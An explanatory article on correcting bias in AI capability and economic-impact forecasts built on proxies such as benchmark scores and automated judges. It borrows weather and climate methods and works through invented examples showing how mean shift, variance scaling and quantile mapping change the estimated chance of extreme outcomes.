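# Correcting bias in AI capability and impact forecasts built on imperfect proxies, and what each correction does to the tails

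## Proxy models, bias and tails in AI forecasting

In forecasting, bias correction means adjusting numbers from an imperfect source so that they agree better with real measurements. The US weather service has issued corrected forecasts nationwide since 1972, and climate scientists routinely correct their simulations. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) need similar corrections because the quantity of interest is usually hard to observe. Nobody can yet measure how many hours next year's AI models will save office workers, or how often those models will do serious damage once millions of people use them. So forecasters start from something they can observe today, such as a test score, and adjust it as well as they can.

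### Target, proxy and transfer function

The target is the real quantity that a forecast is about. A proxy model, or proxy, is anything that produces numbers to use in the target's place. When a garden thermometer is used to measure air temperature, for example, the air temperature is the target and the reading is the proxy. If the thermometer hangs on a sunny wall, it might read about 2 °C too high. This systematic part of the difference between proxy and target is the bias. More readings do not shrink it, so the average of a thousand readings from the same wall would also be about 2 °C too high.

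The owner can find the bias by borrowing an accurate thermometer for a month and recording both temperatures each morning. Those thirty pairs are her calibration sample, the cases for which she knows both proxy and target. The rule she draws from them, "subtract 2", is a transfer function, which turns a proxy value into a corrected value. After returning the accurate thermometer, she keeps subtracting 2 because she assumes the wall still adds the same amount. This is the stationarity assumption, and it fails if a tree grows and shades the wall.

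Suppose the target is the hours per week that an AI assistant saves an office worker, and the proxy is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a marking scheme. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job. Even with a correlation, a forecaster can't convert scores into hours without systems for which somebody has measured both.

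Such measurements are scarce. The technology news site The Decoder describes a randomised field experiment by Microsoft and the US National Bureau of Economic Research with 7,137 workers at 66 companies, in which active users spent roughly two fewer hours a week on email. The experiment covered one kind of assistant in one period, so it provides only one data point for fitting a trend. Public data are limited even where both quantities come from laboratories. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. Costa also points out that an AI model's benchmark result depends on the version of the test, the prompts, the computing budget and the scoring procedure,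 so the bias of a proxy can change while the AI system stays the same.

AI forecasters use benchmark scores as a proxy for capability, small tests for behaviour in deployment, and automated judges for human ones. They also use activity, such as the number of code changes, as a proxy for useful output, and opinions, such as workers' survey answers about how much AI helps them, as a proxy for outcomes.

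A proxy can differ greatly from what it stands for. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes from a well-known coding benchmark. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Opinions are imperfect proxies too. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures for value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated such gains. Some proxies combine more than one substitution. Epoch AI used code changes in place of work and automated judgement in place of measured time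 when it had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 code changes in a public OpenAI repository. Benchmarks are the most common proxy, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the reliance on them to anticipate automation fundamentally flawed.

### Four kinds of error

*Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* (Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues, 2017) defines bias as any difference between a modelled property and the real one that does not come from sampling uncertainty. The property may be a mean, a variance or a 100-year return value (a level exceeded about once a century). This climate science definition is wider than the everyday one, in which "bias" often means only that an average is too high or too low. Under the wider definition, a proxy can be unbiased in its average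 and badly biased in its extremes.

We can write the reading as *x* = *h*(*y*) + *e*, where *y* is the target, *h* is a systematic distortion and *e* is random noise that averages to zero. For the thermometer on the sunny wall, *h*(*y*) = *y* + 2, which raises the average by 2 and leaves the spread unchanged.

A thermometer in a sheltered corner might have *h*(*y*) = 15 + 0.8(*y* − 15), so it reads 3 °C on a 0 °C morning and 27 °C on a 30 °C afternoon. If the yearly average is 15 °C, it gets the average right but understates the spread, making both cold and hot days look too mild. An instrument that is accurate up to 35 °C but reads 35 °C on every hotter day gets the shape of the distribution wrong. Its readings pile up at 35 °C, and shifting or stretching the scale can't recover the differences between those days.

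Automated judges, AI models that mark other models' answers, show all these distortions. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges differed from human raters in strictness and in the range of marks they used. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes judges whose marks bunch in the middle of the scale or at its ends, an error of spread or shape.

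A correction cannot remove noise, because it acts on the reading alone. If the thermometer showed 10 °C on two mornings when the air was really at 9 and 11, any transfer function would give both mornings the same corrected value. Averaging several independent readings would help, but it requires more data. Subasic and colleagues show how much noise can remain after correction. They compared 17 ways of adjusting judges' marks to human ratings, using 62,621 judgements by four AI models, and 14 of the methods gave a statistically significant improvement on the raw marks. Yet the median rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 when two raters put all items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.494 both before and after the adjustment. Most of the methods could not have changed it, because a rule that never puts a lower mark above a higher one cannot reorder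 the items.

Some of the remaining error is systematic, because judges also react to the length and style of an answer. A transfer function whose only input is the mark cannot separate this error from noise. A correction that also used the answer's length might remove part of it.

Measurements of the target have noise too. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore reports AI models' results as a percentage of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

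### Two meanings of calibration

In engineering and climate work, calibrating a proxy means fitting its transfer function to measurements. In forecasting, calibration describes how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities to bring them closer to those frequencies.

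A forecaster can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated in this second sense. Suppose she gives a 90% probability to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen, then gives 10% to each of another 100 and 30 happen. Her average probability of 50% matches the share of events that happened, but her forecasts in both groups were 20 points too confident.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports directional bias and expected calibration error separately for three AI models that answered yes-or-no forecasting questions. Directional bias is the average of the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini, so all three gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averages the gap between probability and observed frequency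 across the bins. It was 0.115, 0.079 and 0.149, respectively. The two figures are close for each model, which suggests that most of the miscalibration was a simple upward shift. The direction of the shift may differ on other questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes" on questions about future scientific advances, while most of the other models leaned towards "no".

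The two meanings share some mathematics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) examines corrections for an AI system that forecasts events, including Platt scaling, a standard formula for recalibrating probabilities. Subasic and colleagues regard Platt scaling as the same basic operation as adjusting a judge's marks. In both cases, the analyst shifts and rescales one set of numbers to match another.

### Why the tails matter

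A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. If the 0.99 quantile of weekly time savings is five hours, 99% of workers save less than that. The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution.

Many decisions depend on the tail of a forecast. A company can use average hours saved to judge whether a software licence pays for itself. But a government planning for job losses needs to know how many workers could hand over most of their week's work to AI, and a safety team needs to know the chance of a severe failure. A correct average answers neither question. Suppose three analysts correct the same benchmark-based forecast and agree that workers will save two hours a week on average, but their corrected distributions differ in spread or shape (negative savings are time lost).

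| Corrected distribution | Average (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Share of workers who save more than 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 2 | 1 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| Normal, wider | 2 | 1.5 | about 1 in 260 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 2 | 1 | about 1 in 570 |

The wider spread makes the extreme group about 120 times as large. The Laplace curve makes it 55 times as large, even though its average and standard deviation match those of the first row. Comparing averages would not distinguish the three forecasts, and comparing standard deviations would not distinguish the Laplace curve from the first row.

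Calibration data are also scarcest in the tail. A sample of 100 cases contains on average one case above the true 0.99 quantile, and 37% of such samples contain none. The analyst then must extend the transfer function beyond her data, and the result depends on the method she picks.

### Origins in weather and climate work

The methods grew out of weather forecasting. Glahn (2020), in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, describes a 1948 study in which William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of air circulation high above it. Klein's rule gave the right class of rainfall about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. Klein had fitted the rule to observed maps, so it did not allow for forecast errors.

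By the mid-1960s Glahn had concluded that the rule should be fitted to the forecasts, so that it would correct their systematic errors. This required a long run of output from one numerical weather model, but models were changing fast at the time. He and Dale Lowry defined the method, model output statistics (MOS), in a December 1972 paper. According to Dallavalle (2020), a MOS forecast of the probability of rain had already replaced forecasters' judgement-based forecast for the contiguous United States in January 1972. Gneiting (2005) later extended the method to ensembles, which are sets of parallel forecasts.

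The US weather agency still uses MOS, mostly as linear regression on several variables. According to NOAA's *What is MOS?*, short samples are inadequate, the equations do not account for unusual climatic conditions, and a change of weather model requires new equations fitted to a new sample. Collecting a new sample for each model would be hard in AI, where developers replace their models within months.

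Climate scientists have a harder task because a simulated year in a climate model does not correspond to any particular real year. They cannot pair each simulation with an observation, as weather forecasters can, so they can compare only long-run distributions. They then fit a transfer function to a reference period and apply it to the simulated future. The methods that Maraun and colleagues discuss range from a simple shift of the mean to quantile mapping, which adjusts each quantile separately. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) also distinguishes between paired and unpaired data. AI forecasters work with both kinds. Human and automated marks for the same answers are paired, while last year's benchmark scores and this year's survey of workers are not.

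Other fields arrived at similar corrections. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) tests correcting the central bank's forecasts by the average of its recent errors. Educational testers have long converted scores from one exam to the scale of another, and *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) applies this method, called score equating, to AI benchmarks.

Climate science's vocabulary is largely an analogy when applied to AI forecasts, because people who predict AI capability or its economic effects usually perform these operations informally or under other names. Some work does apply the methods directly, and several examples date from 2026. Yang and colleagues use quantile mapping, under that name, to bring an automated judge's marks into line with human responses, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fits a similar map for automated judges that grade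 text. In *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, Choi and O'Hagan (2026) recommend trying quantile mapping first when an AI system has filled in missing data and the analyst has a small set of true values. They expect it to work best when the AI system's values are in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) comes closest to the climate scientists' problem, giving a formula for the bias in an existing forecast of rare AI failures and ways to remove it. Correcting automated judges is easier because the answers already exist and people can mark a sample of them, whereas the correction for a forecast of next year's AI systems has to be estimated from older ones.

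## Correcting the mean and the spread

The simplest corrections use only averages and standard deviations from the calibration sample. Mean shift and ratio scaling correct the average, and variance scaling also corrects the spread. The choice among them can change the estimated chance of an extreme outcome by a factor of thousands.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a proxy model predicts how many hours a week an AI system will save each team in a large company. In the calibration sample, its predictions have a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2, while measured savings have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. The predictions are therefore too low on average and vary too little between teams. For next year's AI system, the model predicts a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. All the distributions are normal.

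The company wants to know the chance that a team will save more than 25 hours a week. In the uncorrected forecast, 25 hours is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a chance of about 2 in 100 million.

In the formulas below, *x* is the proxy's prediction for one team. In the calibration sample, the predictions have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the measured savings have mean *M* and standard deviation *S*.

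### Mean shift

Mean shift adds the difference between the two calibration means to every prediction:

corrected value = *x* + (*M* − *m*)

The difference is 2 hours, so a team corrects a prediction of 16 hours to 18. The forecast mean rises from 14 to 16 hours and the standard deviation stays at 2. The 25-hour mark is now 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of passing it is about 3 in a million.

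The analyst only has to estimate the mean prediction and the mean measurement, and doesn't need to know which prediction belongs to which measurement. But every team's prediction shifts by the same amount, so the corrected forecast keeps the proxy's spread and shape, including any errors in them.

### Ratio scaling

Ratio scaling multiplies every prediction by the ratio of the means:

corrected value = *x* × *M*/*m*

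The ratio is 1.2, so 16 hours becomes 19.2 hours. The forecast mean becomes 16.8 hours and the standard deviation becomes 2.4 hours. The chance of saving more than 25 hours is about 3 in 10,000.

This correction also requires only two means. It changes the spread only as a by-product, since the factor contains no information about how much measured savings vary. If the proxy had been too high on average, ratio scaling would have narrowed a spread that was already too narrow. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stays at 0.14 after the correction, compared with 0.33 for measured savings in the calibration sample.

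Climate scientists call both mean shift and ratio scaling "linear scaling". They typically correct temperature by adding a term and rainfall by multiplying by a factor (Teutschbein and Seibert, 2013, *Is bias correction of regional climate model (RCM) simulations possible for non-stationary conditions?*).

### Variance scaling

Variance scaling combines a mean shift with a change of spread. If *f* is the mean of the new forecast, the formula is:

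corrected value = *f* + (*M* − *m*) + (*S*/*s*) × (*x* − *f*)

The first two terms give the corrected mean, 16 hours. The last term doubles each team's distance from the mean, because *S*/*s* is 2. A team predicted to save 16 hours is 2 hours above the forecast mean, so it ends up 4 hours above the corrected mean, at 20. The corrected forecast has a standard deviation of 4 hours, and the chance of saving more than 25 hours is 1.2%. *Trend-preserving bias adjustment and statistical downscaling with ISIMIP3BASD (v1.0)* (Lange, 2019) describes a climate procedure that works in a similar order, correcting monthly means first and then the day-to-day variation around them.

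Some authors instead measure the distance from the calibration mean, which gives *M* + (*S*/*s*) × (*x* − *m*). This formula appears in the University of Toronto's *Bias-Correction Methods*, a guide for users of climate data. In the example, it would also double the predicted 4-hour rise (from 10 to 14 hours), so the corrected mean would be 20 hours and the chance of saving more than 25 hours would be 11%.

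*Calibration Strategies* (Ho, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) compares this second formula with a "change factor" method, which applies the proxy's predicted change to the measured values. In the invented example, the change factor method adds 4 hours to every measured saving, giving a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, the same as the first version of variance scaling. Ho and colleagues used a climate model whose European summer temperatures varied too much, with a standard deviation more than 50% too large in parts of southern Europe. For 2070–2099, the two methods differed by around 2 °C in southern Europe's mean temperature. In the 0.99 quantile, roughly the hottest day of a summer, they differed by more than 3 °C there and by up to 4 °C in some places further north. Ho and colleagues found no obvious reason to prefer either method.

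Variance scaling requires two more estimates than a mean shift, and it doesn't change the shape of the distribution. This does no harm if the distributions are normal, and the University of Toronto guide notes that its version then gives the same result as quantile mapping. The guide advises against the method when extremes matter, because a distribution that looks roughly normal may not be normal in its tails. Replacing the normal curve with a Laplace curve of the same mean and standard deviation would raise the chance of saving more than 25 hours from 1.2% to 2.1%, but it would raise the chance of saving more than 40 hours from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000.

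Stretching the predictions also stretches their noise. Teutschbein and Seibert advise against variance scaling partly because it tends to produce a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected data has. In the example's calibration sample, if the correlation between predicted and measured savings were 0.5, the typical (root-mean-square) error for a single team would be 3.5 hours after a mean shift and 4 hours after variance scaling. Variance scaling would give the smaller error only if the correlation were above 0.75. So an analyst might use variance scaling to estimate how many teams will save more than 25 hours, and a mean shift to predict the savings of a particular team.

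### Why the tail moves more than the mean

The table compares the results. The 18-hour column shows a less extreme outcome.

| Correction | Mean (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Chance of more than 18 hours | Chance of more than 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 | 2.3% | about 2 in 100 million |
| Mean shift | 16 | 2 | 16% | about 3 in a million |
| Ratio scaling | 16.8 | 2.4 | 31% | about 3 in 10,000 |
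| Variance scaling | 16 | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |

The corrected means differ by less than an hour, but the chance of saving more than 25 hours is about 3,600 times higher under variance scaling than under a mean shift. Out of 10,000 teams, about 120 would save that much under variance scaling, and probably none would under a mean shift. Ratio scaling and variance scaling give exactly the same chance of saving more than 18 hours, but their chances of saving more than 25 differ by a factor of almost 40.

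The reason is that the chance of passing a threshold depends on *z*, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold. For a normal distribution with *z* above about 2, the chance is roughly

e^(−*z*²/2) / (*z*√(2π))

The square in the exponent makes the chance fall faster the further out the threshold is. Moving from *z* = 0 to *z* = 1 reduces it by a factor of three, from 50% to 16%, while moving from 4.5 to 5.5 reduces it by a factor of about 180. This is why adding only 2 hours to the mean had such a large effect. Doubling the standard deviation halves *z* from 4.5 to 2.25 and divides *z*²/2 by four, from about 10.1 to 2.5.

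The disagreement looks smaller in hours. The 0.99 quantile is 20.7 hours after a mean shift, 22.4 after ratio scaling and 25.3 after variance scaling. The three corrections therefore give fairly similar estimates of how much a company's top 1% of teams will save, but they differ more on how many teams will pass a fixed high threshold.

Quantities that depend only on the average are even less sensitive to the choice of correction. The total saving of 10,000 teams is 160,000 hours a week after either a mean shift or variance scaling. Climate scientists see the same contrast in degree days, which add up how far temperatures lie above or below a threshold. *What is the uncertainty in degree-day projections due to different calibration methodologies* gives a formula for expected degree days and shows that the uncertainty from the choice of correction depends on how nonlinear that formula is.

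### Adding or multiplying

Adding 2 hours (a mean shift) and multiplying by 1.2 (ratio scaling) both turn a prediction of 10 hours into 12, but their results diverge as forecasts leave the calibration range. A prediction of 40 hours becomes 42 after the mean shift and 48 after ratio scaling. If the analyst has paired data, she can plot the error against the prediction. A roughly constant error suggests using a mean shift, and an error that grows in proportion to the prediction suggests ratio scaling. When the calibration sample covers only a narrow range, the plot may not show which correction fits better, and she has to rely on what she knows about the quantity.

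Ratio scaling makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. Suppose a thermometer averages 10 °C when the air averages 12 °C. Ratio scaling multiplies each reading by 12/10, so 20 °C becomes 24 °C. The same calculation in Fahrenheit gives the equivalent of 22.7 °C, because zero is at a different temperature on that scale. A mean shift gives 22 °C in either unit.

Because rainfall has a true zero, multiplying it by a factor keeps dry days dry. Adding 2 mm to every day would make it rain on those days, and subtracting 2 mm would make their rainfall negative. In Lange's method, changes in temperature and air pressure are additive, while changes in rainfall and wind speed are mostly multiplicative. The choice is not always obvious. Lange treats changes in longwave radiation (heat radiated down from the atmosphere) as additive, whereas the earlier procedure multiplied its average by a factor.

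Ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If a proxy predicted an average saving of 0.1 hours and the measured average was 2, the correction factor would be 20, and a later prediction of 3 hours would become 60. Lange keeps his multiplicative changes between 0.01 and 100 for this kind of reason. Hours saved can also be negative, because a team can lose time. A factor of 1.2 would turn a predicted loss of 5 hours into a loss of 6, even though the calibration sample shows that the proxy is too pessimistic on average.

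Multiplying also suits quantities that grow by repeated doubling, such as AI time horizons. Suppose a proxy gave 30 minutes for AI systems whose true time horizon was an hour, and now gives 8 hours for a new system. A mean shift would add 30 minutes, giving 8.5 hours, while ratio scaling would double the estimate to 16 hours. If the proxy has given half the true value at every level so far, 16 hours is more plausible. Forecasters who fit trends to the logarithm of a quantity implicitly use ratio scaling when they correct by adding a constant, because this multiplies the original quantity.

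Benchmark scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a proxy averages 70% when the target averages 80%. For a new score of 90%, a mean shift gives 100% and ratio scaling gives an impossible 103%. One solution is to correct the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds are 2.33 at 70% and 4 at 80%, so the correction multiplies the odds by 1.71. A score of 90% has odds of 9, which become 15.4, or 94%. The corrected score can approach 100% but never pass it. For relative humidity, which also lies between 0 and 100%, Lange uses a beta distribution, which gives no probability to values outside fixed limits.

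### Estimating the spread from few cases

Variance scaling gave a chance of 1.2% because the measured savings had a standard deviation of exactly 4 hours. In practice the analyst estimates this figure from her calibration sample, and a small sample can give a poor estimate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation when the sample standard deviation is 4 hours, and the chance of saving more than 25 hours at each end of the interval.

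| Teams measured | Standard deviation (hours) | Chance of more than 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 | 0.05% to 11% |
| 30 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 0.2% to 4.7% |
| 100 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 0.5% to 2.6% |

With ten teams, the highest plausible answer is about 200 times the lowest. Even with 100 teams, it is about five times the lowest. The calculation treats only the measured standard deviation as uncertain, so the real uncertainty is larger.

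For a question about the tail, an analyst with ten cases would do better to apply variance scaling with several plausible standard deviations and report the range than to use a mean shift. A mean shift doesn't require an estimate of the spread, but it implicitly sets *S*/*s* to 1. In the example, it gives a chance of 3 in a million, far below the whole range for ten teams.

Climate scientists typically calibrate on 30 years of data, because shorter periods can give very noisy distributions and longer ones usually contain a climate trend (Lehner, Nadeem and Formayer, 2023, *Evaluating skills and issues of quantile-based bias adjustment for climate change scenarios*). Correcting each calendar month separately leaves about 900 daily values per month, although neighbouring days are not independent. AI forecasters often have far fewer cases. Costa, for example, found both training compute and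 a time horizon for only seven AI systems.

### Tests on rainfall and temperature

Lafon, Dadson and colleagues (2013), in *Bias correction of daily precipitation simulated by a regional climate model*, compared simple and distribution-wide corrections of simulated British rainfall from 1961 to 2000. They fitted each correction to thirty of the forty years, compared the corrected rainfall with observations from the ten consecutive years left out, and repeated this for all 31 possible ten-year periods.

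Their simple methods were ratio scaling and a power law, *ax*^*b*, in which *b* adjusts the coefficient of variation and *a* then adjusts the mean. They also tested two kinds of quantile mapping. One fits gamma distributions, a family of lopsided curves for positive quantities, to the simulated and observed rainfall. The other, empirical quantile mapping, uses the ranked data without assuming a curve. The table gives relative errors averaged across six regions, so 0.23 means a statistic was off by 23% on average. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are.

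| Statistic | Uncorrected | Ratio scaling | Power law | Gamma mapping | Empirical mapping (25 quantiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | above 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | above 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Skewness | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Kurtosis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

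Ratio scaling corrected the mean as well as any other method, but it removed only a third of the error in the standard deviation and, as its formula implies, did not improve the coefficient of variation. The power law and gamma mapping nearly eliminated the error in the spread but left much of the error in skewness and kurtosis, the statistics that describe the tails most directly.

Empirical mapping had the smallest errors in skewness and kurtosis, but it sometimes failed badly. With 25 quantiles, errors in northern Scotland alone raised the average errors in the mean and standard deviation above 1. Lafon and colleagues traced such failures to places and months where the climate model simulated far too little light rain, which made the correction factors for some quantiles unrealistically large.

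Lafon and colleagues reported a seventh region, in south-west England, separately. There, every method brought the standard deviation closer to observations in at least 76% of the tests, but none improved skewness or kurtosis in more than 11%. They concluded that the mean and standard deviation can be corrected robustly, but that none of the methods could do this for skewness and kurtosis. They preferred gamma mapping overall, provided both sets of rainfall data fit a gamma distribution.

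Teutschbein and Seibert ran a harder test on temperature, fitting corrections to the 20 coldest years in a 40-year record and applying them to the 20 warmest. They used 15 climate models and five Swedish river catchments. In spring, the error in average temperature fell from 0.92 °C to 0.19 °C after a mean shift and to 0.30 °C after quantile mapping, which they call distribution mapping. In winter, the mean shift left the error almost unchanged, at 1.14 °C compared with 1.13 °C before correction, while quantile mapping cut it to 0.55 °C. In summer and autumn the two methods were about equal. The mean shift did well in every season except winter, but these figures measure only averages. It was the only method that could not adequately correct the standard deviation, even in the years used for fitting.

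## Quantile mapping and values outside the observed range

Unlike variance scaling, quantile mapping also corrects the shape of the proxy's distribution. It matches each proxy value to a measured value, but proxy values above the calibration sample's range have no measured match, so the corrected tail depends largely on the analyst's rule for extending the correction.

### Matching ranks

To apply quantile mapping, the analyst first finds the new prediction's rank in the calibration sample, meaning the share of predictions there that are at or below it. She then looks up the measured value with the same rank among the measurements.

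In the invented example, predicted savings had a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2 in the calibration sample, while measured savings had a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. A prediction of 12 hours is higher than 84% of the calibration predictions. The measured saving that is higher than 84% of the others is 16 hours, so 12 becomes 16. As a formula:

corrected value = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*))

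Here *F*(*x*) is the proxy's distribution function, the share of calibration predictions at or below *x*. *G* is the same function for the measurements, and its inverse, *G*⁻¹, turns a share back into hours. The table applies the formula at several ranks.

| Rank in the calibration sample | Predicted saving (hours) | Measured saving (hours) | Correction (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 6.9 | −0.6 |
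| 25% | 8.7 | 9.3 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 |
| 75% | 11.3 | 14.7 | +3.3 |
| 90% | 12.6 | 17.1 | +4.6 |
| 99% | 14.7 | 21.3 | +6.7 |

A mean shift would add 2 hours in every row. Quantile mapping lowers the smallest predictions and raises the largest ones by more than 6 hours.

Like a mean shift, quantile mapping doesn't require paired data. A good match between the corrected and measured distributions therefore doesn't show that the proxy ranks the teams correctly, because predictions drawn at random would match just as well after mapping.

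For next year's AI system, the proxy predicts a mean of 14 hours and a standard deviation of 2. The mapping converts 14 hours to 20 because 14 is the 98th percentile of the calibration predictions and 20 is the 98th percentile of measured savings. It therefore treats an average team next year like one of the top 2% of teams in the calibration sample. The corrected forecast has a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4, which gives a 10.6% chance that a team will save more than 25 hours. Variance scaling gives the same result if it measures distances from the calibration mean, because the mapping between two normal distributions is a straight line. Both methods double the predicted rise in the average, whereas some variants of quantile mapping keep it unchanged.

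### Lookup tables and fitted curves

Empirical quantile mapping works directly from the data. With 1,000 predictions and 1,000 measurements, the analyst sorts both lists and pairs the smallest prediction with the smallest measurement, and so on up the lists. A graph of these pairs is called a quantile–quantile plot. *Bias Correction of GCM Precipitation by Quantile Mapping* (Cannon, Sobie and Murdock, 2015) compares the method to a lookup table built by interpolating between the points of this plot.

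A lookup table can follow any shape, but its top entry depends on one prediction and one measurement. Across repeated samples of 1,000 teams, the median measured saving would typically vary by about 0.16 hours and the largest by about 1.4 hours. An empirical mapping includes this noise in its correction as though it were bias.

Parametric quantile mapping replaces both lists with fitted curves and calculates *F* and *G*⁻¹ from them. In the example, two normal curves require only four numbers. The curves smooth out the noise and can be used to correct any prediction, however large. But most of the data used to fit a curve lie near its middle, so the tail depends heavily on which family of curves the analyst picks. With normal curves for both, the 0.99 quantile of next year's corrected savings is 29.3 hours. If she kept the normal curve for the predictions but used a Laplace curve with the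 same mean and standard deviation for the measured savings, it would be 43 hours.

Climate scientists disagree about whether quantile mapping works better with ranked data or fitted curves. Cannon and colleagues cite a comparison in which methods based on ranked data tended to outperform fitted curves, but Lafon and colleagues preferred fitted gamma curves. Holthuijzen, Beckage and colleagues (2022) say in *Robust bias-correction of precipitation extremes using a novel hybrid empirical quantile-mapping method* that the gamma curve is generally inadequate for the most extreme rainfall.

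### Above the highest calibration value

A lookup table has no entries beyond the largest value in the calibration sample. Byun and Hamlet (2024), in *An improved empirical quantile mapping approach for bias correction of extreme values*, call this a fundamental challenge for quantile mapping when future simulations differ from past ones. The same problem can easily arise in AI forecasting, because new systems often score higher than every older system for which anyone has measured the target.

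With 1,000 calibration cases in the example, the largest prediction would be about 16.5 hours and the largest measured saving about 25.0 hours. About 11% of next year's predictions exceed 16.5 hours. The 0.99 quantile of all next year's predictions is 18.7 hours, which only about 1 in 130,000 predictions would reach under the calibration distribution. To correct an 18.7-hour prediction, the analyst needs the measured saving with the same rank, but cannot read it directly from 1,000 measurements.

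The table compares four ways to extend the correction. Each assumes something different about how the proxy behaves beyond the data.

| Rule for predictions above 16.5 hours | Assumption | 0.99 quantile (hours) | Chance of more than 28 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the largest measured saving | Savings cannot go higher | 25.0 | 0 |
| Add the last correction (8.5 hours) | The error has stopped growing | 27.1 | 0.3% |
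| Multiply by the last ratio (1.51) | The error grows in proportion to the prediction | 28.3 | 1.2% |
| Continue the straight line, or use the normal curves | The error keeps growing as it did within the sample | 29.3 | 2.3% |

The four corrected means all lie between 19.8 and 20 hours, but the number of teams out of 10,000 that would save more than 28 hours is 0, about 30, about 120 or about 230, depending on the rule. All the rules except capping give a 10% to 11% chance of saving more than 25 hours, which is the edge of the calibration sample.

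Climate studies often add the last correction in the lookup table to values beyond the observed range. Rahimi, Hoque and colleagues (2024), in *Future Climate Projections for South Florida*, point out that this assumes high quantiles have the same bias in the past and the future, which can lead to poor projections of extremes. The method also depends on the noisiest entry in the table, because the last correction is the difference between the two datasets' largest values.

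Continuing a straight line means extending the quantile–quantile plot beyond its last point. In the example, the true slope is 2 because measured savings vary twice as much as predicted ones. An analyst who estimated the slope from a few high points might get 1.5 or 2.5. The 0.99 quantile would then be 28.2 or 30.4 hours, and the chance of saving more than 28 hours would be 1.2% or 3.2%. Adding the last correction is the same as using a slope of 1.

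### Capping in practice

Capping makes sense when the target has a real limit, such as 100% on a test. Otherwise it creates an artificial limit. In the example, it would assign exactly 25.0 hours to about 11% of teams and erase the differences between them. Byun and Hamlet propose an extrapolation rule that keeps simulated extremes in their original order.

Some AI forecasting software also caps the tails of its forecasts. *t₀* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes t0-alpha, an AI model that forecasts series such as electricity demand. The model produces five quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the released software returns the 0.9 quantile if a user requests a higher one. Across 97 forecasting tasks, only 89.3% of outcomes fell below the values it gave as 0.99 quantiles. A user who requested the level that demand would exceed 1% of the time would therefore get a level that it exceeded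 about 11% of the time.

Meyer and colleagues then tried exponential tails, which need no further training. They drew each upper tail through the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles, which makes the gap between the 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles about 2.5 times the gap between the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles. The share of outcomes below the 0.99 quantile rose to 98.4%, and quantile loss, a standard measure of error, fell from 0.164 to 0.088 at that level.

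They also compared other forecasting models on 12 datasets. TiRex, whose software caps its tails in the same way, had 89.3% of outcomes below its 0.99 quantile. Chronos-2, whose developers trained it to produce that quantile directly, had 98.4%. But Chronos-2 was less well calibrated nearer the middle. Only 74.4% of outcomes fell between its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, when 80% should have. For t0-alpha, the figure was 79.8%.

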